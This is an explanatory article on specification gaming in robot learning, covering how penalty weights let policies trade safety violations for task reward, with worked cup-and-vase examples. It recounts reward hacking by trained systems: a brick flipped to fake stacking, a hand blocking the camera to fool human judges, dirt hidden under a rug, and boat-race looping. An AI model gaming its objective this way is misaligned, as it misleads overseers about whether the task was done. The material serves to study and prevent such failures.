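# Specification gaming in imitation and safety-penalised training: how robot policies trade away penalty terms

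## How a robot policy is trained on a task and a safety penalty together

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but fails to do what its designer intended. When the objective is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. A common setting for it in robotics is an objective that adds a task term and a weighted safety penalty. Because the training algorithm optimises the sum, a robot can score higher by doing its task slightly better while breaking its safety limits slightly more, or by reducing the measured penalty without becoming safer.

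The policy is the part that learns. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a force reading at the wrist) to its next action. A rollout is one run of the policy, in simulation or on the robot.

As an invented running example, suppose a robot arm has to place a cup on a shelf without the arm or the cup touching a vase that stands close to the direct path. A longer path goes around the vase with room to spare. The rule against touching the vase is a constraint, meaning a requirement that must hold however well the robot performs the task, so placing the cup neatly does not make up for touching the vase. Even a rule this simple needs a measurement before a computer can check it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated manipulation rollouts against a list of safety limits, one of which lets an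 object outside the task move by up to 5 millimetres. A light brush that leaves the vase where it stood would meet that limit but break the rule against touching it.

### Copying demonstrations

Suppose a person steers the arm through the task fifty times while a computer records, at each moment, the state x (joint angles, the positions of cup and vase) and the action u that the person chose. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce such demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recorded pairs as an ordinary regression problem. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, write the loss as

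J(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(xᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

where π_θ is the policy, θ its adjustable parameters and N the number of recorded pairs. If the person moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the left and the policy would have moved it 1 centimetre, the error is 2 centimetres and its square goes into the sum. A miss twice as large counts four times as much. (The ½ only tidies the derivative.)

That formula has no term for the vase. The policy learns to keep a safe distance only to the extent that the demonstrated actions do, and the demonstrations may themselves be unsafe. Cao and Borrelli explicitly allow for this. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, give the example of a human driver who sometimes exceeds the speed limit. They also point out that movements that are safe for the demonstrator can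 be unsafe for a robot with a different shape or different motors. For example, a human wrist may fit past a vase that a bulky gripper would hit.

Even with perfect demonstrators, behaviour cloning has another weakness, because the recorded states are only the ones the demonstrator reached. Once the arm drifts 2 centimetres towards the vase, it is in a state that no demonstration covered, so its next action is partly a guess and can take it further off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

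Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The team trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations, runs it, and records the states it reaches. The expert then labels each state with the action it would take there. The team adds these labelled states to the earlier data, retrains the policy on the full dataset, and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the decisions so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that won't matter later. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a racing game and a planning algorithm as the expert for Super Mario Bros.

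For the cup task, DAgger adds examples of what to do when the arm is already too close to the vase, which the fifty demonstrations lacked. This changes which states the training data cover, but the loss still measures how closely the policy resembles the expert. The learner also has to get into bad positions before anyone can label them, which is less of a problem in simulation than with a real vase.

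### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, and after every step a program returns a number, the reward r, that says how well things are going. For the cup this might be the distance gained towards the shelf, plus a bonus once the cup stands on it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, which Nguyen Canh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Interaction*, write in the usual way as

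J_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

E stands for an average over rollouts, since starting positions and outcomes vary. The discount factor γ is at or just below 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for slightly less.

A separate number, the cost c, records unsafe behaviour. In the cup task, c could be 1 on every step where the arm or cup touches the vase and 0 on all others. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly assigns a cost of 1 at the time step of a violation in simulated household tasks. Adding up the costs in each rollout and averaging over rollouts gives J_c(π), just as J_r(π) is calculated from rewards. A designer can keep the reward and the cost separate or subtract the cost from the reward.

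### Adding the two parts together

A safety penalty is a term in the training objective that grows when some measured safety quantity goes past its limit. A penalty weight, written λ, multiplies it. The two standard objectives are

minimise (imitation loss) + λ × (penalty)

maximise J_r(π) − λ × J_c(π)

Some work on real robot arms penalises collisions with a hinge loss, which is zero outside a safety margin and rises in a straight line inside it. *SAMP* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a seven-joint arm to imitate a motion planner. Two loss terms measure how far the predicted pose is from the planner's, a third penalises collisions, and each has its own weight. The collision term measures the distance from each of 1,024 points sampled around the arm to the nearest obstacle, with a margin of 9 centimetres. A point outside the margin adds nothing. A point 4 centimetres from an obstacle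 adds the missing 5, scaled by a factor that shrinks for points further from the arm's surface. *Motion Policy Networks* (2022) had already combined a behaviour cloning loss with a hinge loss on collisions.

Cao and Borrelli, who test on a simulated race car, measure safety from the action instead. A separate program, called a safety filter, finds the action nearest to the policy's proposed action that it classifies as safe. The penalty is the squared distance between the two actions, averaged over the training states. In the cup example, if the policy commands a move that would clip the vase, the filter returns the closest move that would not, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two moves.

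In reinforcement learning, the program usually subtracts the penalty at every step, returning r − λc instead of r. Because expectations add, maximising the expected total of r − λc is the same as maximising J_r − λJ_c, so long as both use the same discount. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run unchanged, since it still receives one number per step. But an algorithm that receives only the combined number cannot distinguish some safe steps from unsafe ones. With λ at 0.8, a step that earns a reward of 1 and touches the vase returns 0.2, and so does a clean step that earns 0.2.

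### What the update responds to

Training adjusts the policy's parameters by gradient descent. It calculates the gradient for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. When the loss is the sum of the task loss and the safety penalty, the gradients of the two terms add together, so they partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

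Suppose half the demonstrators cut close to the vase, so shifting the arm's path a centimetre towards it lowers the imitation loss by 0.05. The same shift raises the safety penalty by 0.2. If the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, the weighted penalty rises by 0.02, the total loss falls by 0.03, and the path moves closer to the vase. If λ is 1, the total would rise by 0.15, so the path moves away. A training log can plot the two terms separately, but the update depends only on the total. A finite weight therefore discourages violations but does not by itself rule them out.

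Keeping the imitation and safety gradients in separate lines of code still trains the policy on a weighted sum of the imitation loss and the penalty. Cao and Borrelli show algebraically that a step of size η down the imitation gradient and a step of size ρ down the safety gradient, both computed at the same point, equal a single step of size η on imitation loss + (ρ/η) × penalty. Choosing the two step sizes therefore sets the penalty weight λ to ρ/η, though the person tuning them may not notice.

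Reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from rollouts, and the estimates are noisy, but overall the updates still move the policy towards a higher combined total.

### Typical penalties for a robot arm

Nguyen Canh and colleagues publish a full list. Their policy controls a simulated six-joint arm that reaches for, picks up, moves and puts down objects, and the reward at each step is a weighted sum of progress terms minus a weighted sum of these penalties:

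| Penalty | What triggers it | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting the ground or the robot itself | 3 | 1.0 |
| Collision | Hitting an object in the scene | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Workspace | Gripper or object outside the permitted area | Grows with distance | 1.0 |
| Gripper tilt | Gripper away from its intended angle | Grows with angle | 1.0 |
| Object tilt | Held object tilted past a threshold | Grows with angle | 1.0 |
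| Jerk | Abrupt changes in the commanded motion | ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖ | 0.05 |
| Step limit | Running out of time | 2 | 1.0 |

The jerk formula compares three successive actions and is zero when the commands change at a steady rate. The step limit concerns efficiency, but it is part of the same sum as the other penalties. The reward for carrying an object towards its target can reach 5 per step at the target, compared with a penalty of 1.5 for bumping something else in the scene.

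Contact force is missing from that list, but it is common elsewhere. A survey, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), describes penalties on excessive contact force as a usual way of building safety into reinforcement learning for such tasks, and also mentions penalties for coming near a joint limit. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) gives an example from robotic assembly, where the reward loses

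c_F × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_threshold)

at each step. F is the measured force, and training draws the threshold at random between 5 and 10 newtons. The coefficient c_F, which is a penalty weight under another name, is 0.2 for inserting a peg and 0.05 for meshing gears or threading a nut. Pressing with 12 newtons against a threshold of 8 thus costs 0.8 per step in the first task and 0.2 in the others. *ContactRL* (2025), on robots that touch people in shared work, has separate weights for reaching the target, for keeping the force safe, for jerk and for proximity.

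*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a problem closely related to the vase problem. The tip of a robot arm has to reach a goal past a set of pillars. Each step inside a pillar carries a penalty of 0.2, and every step carries a small constant penalty, so long detours reduce the total reward. The simulated pillars are not solid, so the arm can pass straight through one, take the penalty for the steps inside, and still receive the reward for reaching the goal.

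### Stating a limit instead

The constrained form of the problem leaves λ out:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here d is a budget that the designer sets in the same units as the cost. The weighted sum penalises every unit of cost equally, whereas under a budget there is no penalty for cost below d, and no amount of reward can compensate for cost above it.

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines a CMDP by adding cost functions C₁ to Cₘ and limits d₁ to dₘ. A policy is feasible if the expected discounted total of each cost is within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. The arm could have one limit for touching the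 vase and another for excess force, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A common solution method reintroduces a weight as a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training.

The budget applies to the expected cost, which is an average over rollouts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It satisfies the constraint even though its cost is four times the budget in one episode out of ten.

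For the cup, let a rollout cost 1 if anything touches the vase at any point and 0 otherwise. The mean cost is then the probability of a touch, and a budget of 0.05 permits a touch in one of every twenty rollouts on average. Only d = 0 expresses the rule as first stated, because costs cannot be negative and any chance of a touch would raise the mean above zero. It is hard to check that a policy meets this limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many trajectories, and estimates it from a finite number. Fifty rollouts without a touch are still compatible with a touch rate of 2 or 3 per cent. Discounting loosens the budget further if the cost is assigned to the step where the touch happens, since with γ at 0.99 a touch at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of one at the start.

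Developers now apply these objectives to vision-language-action models (VLAs) as well as to small, single-purpose policies. A VLA is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning on demonstrations paired with language. Zhang and colleagues pose safety fine-tuning of VLAs as a CMDP, and *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports that current methods rely mainly on soft penalties on expected cumulative cost.

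## Which violations count as specification gaming

An arm trained on any of these objectives can still touch the vase, which may be specification gaming or an ordinary failure. Researchers use the term inconsistently for one common case, where the penalty weight was too low.

### The usual definition and two grasping cases

The DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. Picking up a brick and placing it on another is fairly difficult, so the arm learned to flip the red brick over instead, leaving its bottom face on top.

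Popov and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Their published reward gives 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it. The flipping appeared while they were still designing the reward and had calculated it from the wrong reference point on the brick. Two other behaviours surprised them in the same task. The arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking, and in another case it picked up the brick but never stacked it, because continuing would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

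Human judges can be fooled too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person picks the better of two short video clips of a robot, and a program works out a reward function from those choices. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A camera watching the vase would have the same problem if the arm could block its view.

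Krakovna and colleagues point out that flipping the brick is a good result for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a clever way to score, but not for someone who wants the bricks stacked. They blame the task specification, which they take to include the choice of training environment, rather than the algorithm. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from environments that leave a loophole, but call the boundary fuzzy.

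### Two policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, a proxy that training uses and a true objective that the designer cares about. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total on each. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

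J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are unhackable over a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

A proxy can be hackable just because its weights are wrong. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy counts each as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, the same proxy would be unhackable.

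Now take the objective "reward − λ × cost" for the cup, where cost is 1 if anything touches the vase during a rollout and 0 otherwise. Suppose a wide path never touches the vase and earns a task reward of 9, while a direct path earns 10 but touches the vase in 20 per cent of rollouts. The direct path scores 10 − 0.2λ on average, so it beats the wide path whenever λ is below 5.

The definition also needs a true objective in the form of a reward, so suppose the designer would give up 50 points to prevent one touch. (A rule without exceptions would rank an arm that never moves above one that touches the vase once in a million rollouts, and no finite weight can do that for every policy.) On the true objective the direct path scores 0 and the wide path 9. At λ = 2 the proxy is therefore hackable, and at any λ above 5 it ranks these two policies correctly. But a third policy, a tight path that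 earns 9.3 and touches the vase in 1 per cent of rollouts, causes trouble again:

| Policy | Task reward | Touch rate | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 20 | True objective (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path | 9.0 | 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Tight path | 9.3 | 1% | 9.28 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Direct path | 10.0 | 20% | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

At λ = 20, the direct path has dropped to last place, but the tight path still ranks above the wide path, even though the designer prefers the wide one. The whole ranking matches the designer's preferences only when λ is above 30.

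Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every slight variation of it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. The theorem covers both the set of all policies and the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score, so using a better optimiser does not remove the risk of hacking.

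The proof relies on a policy's visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. We can therefore treat a policy as a point in space and a reward function as a direction, with return increasing along that direction. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. When the policies fill a region of the space, such a step connects two policies in the set.

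In the vase example, this makes every λ except 50 hackable, including 49 and 51, unless the touch rate is the same for every policy or alone determines the task reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't exactly copy the true ranking, because a proxy can tie two policies that the true objective separates. At λ = 30 the wide and tight paths both score 9 and the direct path scores 4, so the proxy fails to separate the wide and tight paths but doesn't reverse any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, as they must when there are only two policies. With just the wide and direct paths, any λ ranks them correctly, reverses them, or makes the proxy trivial by tying them.

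A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A weight of 49, for example, would be unlikely to lead to a broken vase. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises a similar objection, that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive and propose a threshold instead. They start from a base policy and require that proxy and true reward be correlated on the states and actions it visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

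In the cup task, the base policy could be the one cloned from demonstrations. If it earns 8 and touches the vase in 10 per cent of rollouts, its true return is 8 − 5 = 3. Assuming the correlation holds, training that ends on the direct path (true return 0) is reward hacking, but training that ends on the tight path (8.8) is not, even though the arm still hits the vase in 1 per cent of rollouts. Laidlaw and colleagues' test therefore checks whether training has made the policy worse than its starting point, not whether the policy meets a constraint.

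### Five causes of a touched vase

Both formal definitions are about objectives and average returns. In practice, someone looking at a recording of the arm hitting the vase has to work out what caused it, and there are at least five possibilities.

The penalty weight λ may have been too low. In that case, the sensor registered the touch and the program subtracted the penalty, but the direct path still had the higher total. The policy has then traded the penalty away, meaning that the violation improves the combined score. One can check this by scoring a policy known to be safe, even a hand-written one, on the training objective. If the touching policy scores higher and the log includes the penalties for its touches, the objective favours the violation. Retraining with a larger λ should then reduce the touches.

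A penalty can also measure the wrong thing. If the only contact sensors are in the fingertips, the arm's elbow can knock the vase without any penalty appearing in the log. Raising the penalty weight λ does not help, because it multiplies a measured contact of zero. (A policy may also keep an accurately measured penalty low by freezing or ending the rollout early.) A separate measurement, such as the simulator's contact record, can reveal touches that the penalty misses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

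The most convincing test replaces the suspect measurement with a correct one and keeps everything else the same. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, did this with the reward for a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot initially succeeded in 17.2 per cent of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training against Robometer, a learned model that scores a rollout from camera images, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. Since the task, layout and optimiser were the same, the difference came from the reward.

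The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 per cent for the starting policy, 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training on true completion. Success rose after both kinds of training, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the higher wrong-drawer rate after Robometer training.

Sometimes the objective is fine, but the optimiser fails to find a safe policy that would have scored better. Scoring such a policy on the same objective provides the evidence. It also helps to change how the policy explores without changing the objective. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a simulated robot that can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor that cannot tell the difference.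 Before training anything, Osei scored two hand-written policies over 20 layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor's reward and delivered nothing, while the policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 of the four pieces. The comparison showed that the sensor's reward was a bad measure of cleaning.

Osei then subtracted 2 points for each piece the robot hid, and 2 more if it was still carrying a piece at the end. Random exploration rarely finds a way to do the task without hiding pieces, so training also used recorded demonstrations of how to do it. In an early version, newer data gradually overwrote those demonstrations in memory, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the robot trained without any penalty. Since the robot could do much better when the demonstrations stayed in memory, the decline looks like a failure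 of training to find the better policy.

Even the final robot delivered only two pieces and finished holding a third, which left it with 1 point. It would have earned 2 by leaving the third piece on the floor. The violation may still have been a trade, because training discounted later rewards by 5 per cent per step. If the robot picked up the third piece at least 14 steps before the end, the discounted penalty was smaller than the point it gained for picking it up. If it picked the piece up later than that, the violation again looks like a failed search.

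A policy may be safe on the states it saw in training and unsafe on new ones. If the vase always stood on the left in training, the arm may have learned to swing right, and it will hit a vase that stands there. If the same cost measurement is near zero on training layouts and high on new ones, that points to misgeneralisation. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, distinguishes this from reward hacking. In misgeneralisation, the feedback may have been correct, but the system extrapolated it in a way nobody intended.

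Violations caused by simulator errors are harder to classify. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the two-policy test to physics and calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. If the simulated arm brakes harder than the real one, a path that clears the vase in simulation can hit it on the bench, even though the reward and penalty were both right. Running the same commands on both arms would reveal the mismatch. Krakovna and colleagues could call this gaming because they include the training environment in the specification, while someone with a narrower definition would call it a modelling error.

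Finally, there may be no policy that meets every constraint. This requires at least two conflicting demands, since an arm that stays still never touches the vase. For instance, the arm may have to avoid the vase and put the cup on the shelf within five seconds. If the shortest path around the vase takes six seconds at the motors' top speed, no penalty weight will make the arm meet both demands. Showing that no policy can meet every constraint takes a calculation like this one or an exhaustive search by a planner. A failed training run is not enough, because the optimiser may have missed a solution.

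### Is a traded penalty gaming?

Most people would call it specification gaming when a robot policy makes contact with its elbow, where the fingertip sensors can't detect it. It clearly isn't gaming when the policy makes contact because training missed a contact-free solution or because the task is impossible without contact, since the specification did not reward the touch. People disagree about cases where the policy accepts a penalty in exchange for more reward on the task.

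The case against calling it gaming treats λ as the designer's stated trade-off between touches and task reward. With a weight of 2, each touch subtracts two points of task reward. Training found the policy that scores best under that weight, and the log shows every touch. On this argument, gaming requires a loophole, some way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. There was no loophole here, so the designer stated a preference badly and got the behaviour that the stated preference implied. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits this view, since it lists reward hacking and "preference misalignment" as separate failures and treats the second as a matter of fitting the weights.

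The opposing argument is that gaming means meeting the specification as written while missing the outcome the designer intended, and that the specification includes the weights as well as the terms they multiply. On this view, touching the vase is gaming because the designer wanted it left untouched, and a low weight is a cause of gaming, like a badly placed sensor.

The claim that training correctly optimised the objective doesn't help the first side much, since it is also true of the flipped Lego brick. The argument therefore depends entirely on the loophole premise, and some standard cases don't fit it well. Popov and colleagues list the arm that would not let go of its brick alongside the one that flipped it, although nothing they say about the first suggests a faulty measurement. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon,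 hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The game counted the targets correctly, but they were worth too much compared with finishing. Calling the reappearing targets a loophole, a word Krakovna and colleagues do use, stretches the term to cover almost any way of scoring that the designer failed to foresee.

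Suppose a designer deliberately sets λ = 2 because the vase is a plastic pot and a two-point penalty for knocking it seems fair. The arm takes the direct path and touches the pot in one rollout out of five, and the designer is satisfied. Both sides agree that this isn't gaming, because the weighted sum is the true objective. If the designer had chosen the penalty carefully but expected touches to be rare, and was dismayed by one in five, those who require a loophole would still say it isn't gaming. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking, defines it as winning high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". By that definition the second case is gaming, because the designer understood the penalty but not how often the arm would incur it.

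Another designer copied λ = 2 from a paper in which a successful rollout earned 1 point, so one touch cancelled the reward from two successes. A rollout in the cup task earns about 10 points, so the same penalty cancels only a fifth of its reward. The first side cannot say here that training followed a badly stated preference, because this designer never stated one. The argument from intention still applies, and the touches count as gaming.

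But the satisfied designer and the one who copied the weight could have identical code, training logs and policies. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, describes one common use of the term as a property of the trained model, the reward it trained on and the true reward together. Only the true reward differs between these two designers, and no test of the arm can measure it. Defining specification gaming by the designer's intention is therefore better, but the definition works only if someone records that intention. A designer who writes down an acceptable touch rate before training can later tell an acceptable trade-off from a mistake. In either case, the fix is to change the weight or replace it with a limit. When the elbow avoids the sensors, however, the fix is a better sensor.

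## The penalty weight as the price of a violation

The penalty weight λ sets how much task performance has to improve before one more unit of violation lowers the total loss. The effect of a given λ depends on the shape of the penalty, even for a policy that outputs a single number.

### One action and one limit

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper past the vase at 1.5 decimetres per second, and the speed limit there is 1. The policy has to pick a speed v. The imitation loss ½(v − 1.5)² is smallest at the demonstrated speed, and a squared penalty on the excess turns the total into

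½(v − 1.5)² + (λ/2) × max(0, v − 1)²

Above the limit, this total has slope (v − 1.5) + λ(v − 1). Setting the slope to zero gives v = 1 + 0.5/(1 + λ), so the gripper exceeds the limit by 0.5/(1 + λ). This excess is 0.25 at λ = 1, 0.05 at λ = 9 and 0.005 at λ = 99. It shrinks as the weight grows, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

The reason is that a squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, while the imitation loss is still falling there by 0.5 per unit of speed. An excess of 0.01 therefore lowers the imitation loss by almost 0.005 and raises the penalty by only 0.00005 × λ. For any λ below 99, that excess reduces the total loss.

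A linear penalty, λ × max(0, v − 1), rises at the full rate λ as soon as the speed passes the limit. Above the limit, the slope of the total is (v − 1.5) + λ. If λ is below 0.5, the minimum is at v = 1.5 − λ, which is still above the limit. Once λ reaches 0.5, exceeding the limit no longer lowers the total, and the minimum is at v = 1.

| λ | Excess with squared penalty | Excess with linear penalty |
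|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0 |

Optimisation researchers call the linear version an exact penalty, because its minimiser fully satisfies the constraint once the weight passes a finite threshold. The threshold here equals the slope of the imitation loss at the limit, which is 0.5. If the demonstrator moved faster, at 3 decimetres per second, the slope would be 2, and a weight of 0.5 would leave the gripper moving at 2.5 decimetres per second. So a weight that works for one set of demonstrations can be far too low for another, even when the limit is the same.

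### Squared penalties on a whole policy

Cao and Borrelli, whose penalty is the squared distance from each action to the nearest safe one, derive the general version of the first result. Let v now stand for the policy's actions on all the training states together, and ℓ(v) for the task loss. Wherever training settles, meaning that the two gradients cancel,

distance from the safe actions = ‖∇ℓ(v)‖ / λ

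The numerator is the size of the task gradient at that point. For the gripper at λ = 9, the speed is 1.05 and the slope of the imitation loss there is 0.45 in size, so the excess is 0.45/9 = 0.05. If the task gradient stays bounded, multiplying the weight by ten reduces the upper bound on the violation to a tenth.

The proof requires a differentiable task loss and, in every training state, a set of safe actions that includes its own boundary and is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. The set is not convex if a robot can safely swerve left or right around a vase, because the average of those two actions goes straight into it. The proof also requires the task gradient to be nonzero at the best safe point. This condition fails if the demonstrations were already safe, in which case there is no conflict and no excess at any weight.

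The distance is a root-mean-square over the training states, so a value of 0.05 could mean an excess of 0.05 everywhere, or an excess of 0.5 in one state out of a hundred and none in the rest. The formula also may not hold exactly for a real network, because it assumes that training can adjust each action freely. A network shares its parameters across states, and a run may stop before the gradients cancel.

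Designers could compensate by penalising speeds above a stricter limit than the real one. At λ = 9, a penalty that starts at 0.944 makes the gripper settle at 1. But calculating that threshold requires the slope of the task loss at the real limit, which nobody knows in advance for a real policy, so designers have to guess a margin.

A very large weight slows training because it forces gradient descent to use a small step size. Above the limit, the gripper's total loss has curvature 1 + λ, and gradient descent with a step size over 2/(1 + λ) overshoots the minimum by more each time. At λ = 99 the step size has to stay below 0.02. If a policy starts out too slow, only the imitation loss applies, and with steps that small it closes at most 2 per cent of the gap to the demonstrated speed per update, so it needs about 35 updates to halve the gap. At λ = 1 the step size could be fifty times larger.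 Cao and Borrelli give the general condition as a step size below 2/(L + λ), where L bounds the curvature of the task loss.

One experiment tested the effect of the weight on a double integrator, a textbook control problem in which the controller can only push an object forwards or backwards. Position and velocity must stay between −15 and 15, and no push may exceed 1. The task is to stop at position 14, which is close enough to the limit that a policy that approaches too fast overshoots it. A network plans the next 20 pushes, and the controller applies the first one before the network plans again. The plan that minimises the task loss alone breaks the limits at about 70 per cent of the training states. As a safety margin, the penalty uses a bound of 14 instead of 15.

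| λ | Episodes that left the true bounds | Distance from the best safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 4.24 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.39 |
| 30 | 24% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 300 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 1000 | 1% | 0.19 |

The figures are means over three training runs, with 12,000 gradient steps at λ = 0 and 4,000 at the other weights. At λ = 10 the plans are more than 90 per cent closer to the best safe ones, but almost half the episodes still break the limits. Any overshoot counts as a violation, so someone who looked only at the average distance would think the problem was nearly solved.

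The plans come closest to the safe optimum at λ = 100, where one episode in ten still leaves the bounds. Higher weights reduce violations further but slow convergence, and the distance to the optimum starts to grow again. No weight kept all three runs free of violations within 4,000 steps. With plain gradient descent, the step size had to shrink as λ grew, and training on the weighted sum stalled at distances between 0.5 and 1.1.

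The same network could produce plans that were both good and safe. When Cao and Borrelli alternated single task updates with blocks of safety updates, violations stayed at 0 or 1 per cent and the distance at 0.14 to 0.18, with 1,200 to 3,800 gradient steps. The table shows violations falling as λ rises, but on their simulated race car, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 made violations more frequent.

### Shortcuts and collisions

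Many rewards for robot arms penalise events rather than distances, so the total penalty depends on how often violations happen. Suppose a careful policy places the cup in 80 per cent of rollouts and never hits the vase. A shortcut raises the success rate to 95 per cent, but the arm hits the vase in 10 per cent of rollouts. With a reward of 1 per success and a penalty of λ per collision, the careful policy scores 0.80 and the shortcut 0.95 − 0.10λ. The shortcut scores higher whenever λ is below 1.5.

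With a penalty weight of 1, one collision cancels one success, but the shortcut still scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. It gains 0.15 successes for every 0.10 collisions, or 1.5 successes per collision, so it scores lower only when the weight is above 1.5.

Raising λ to 2 rules out this shortcut, but a path that gains more successes per collision could still beat the careful policy, much as the tight path beat the wide one in the previous section. In general, the best policy that never collides comes out on top only if

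λ > [J_r(π) − J_r(π_safe)] / J_c(π)

for every policy π that sometimes collides. In the previous section's table, the ratio is 5 for the direct path and 30 for the tight one, which is why the ranking came right only above 30. The policy that determines the threshold can be one that rarely violates the constraint, because its small gain in reward comes with an even smaller risk. Such policies are also the easiest to miss when a designer picks a weight by watching a few rollouts.

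Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact-penalty theorem for problems with a cost budget d. Their penalty ignores expected cost up to the budget and charges for anything beyond it:

κ × max(0, J_c(π) − d)

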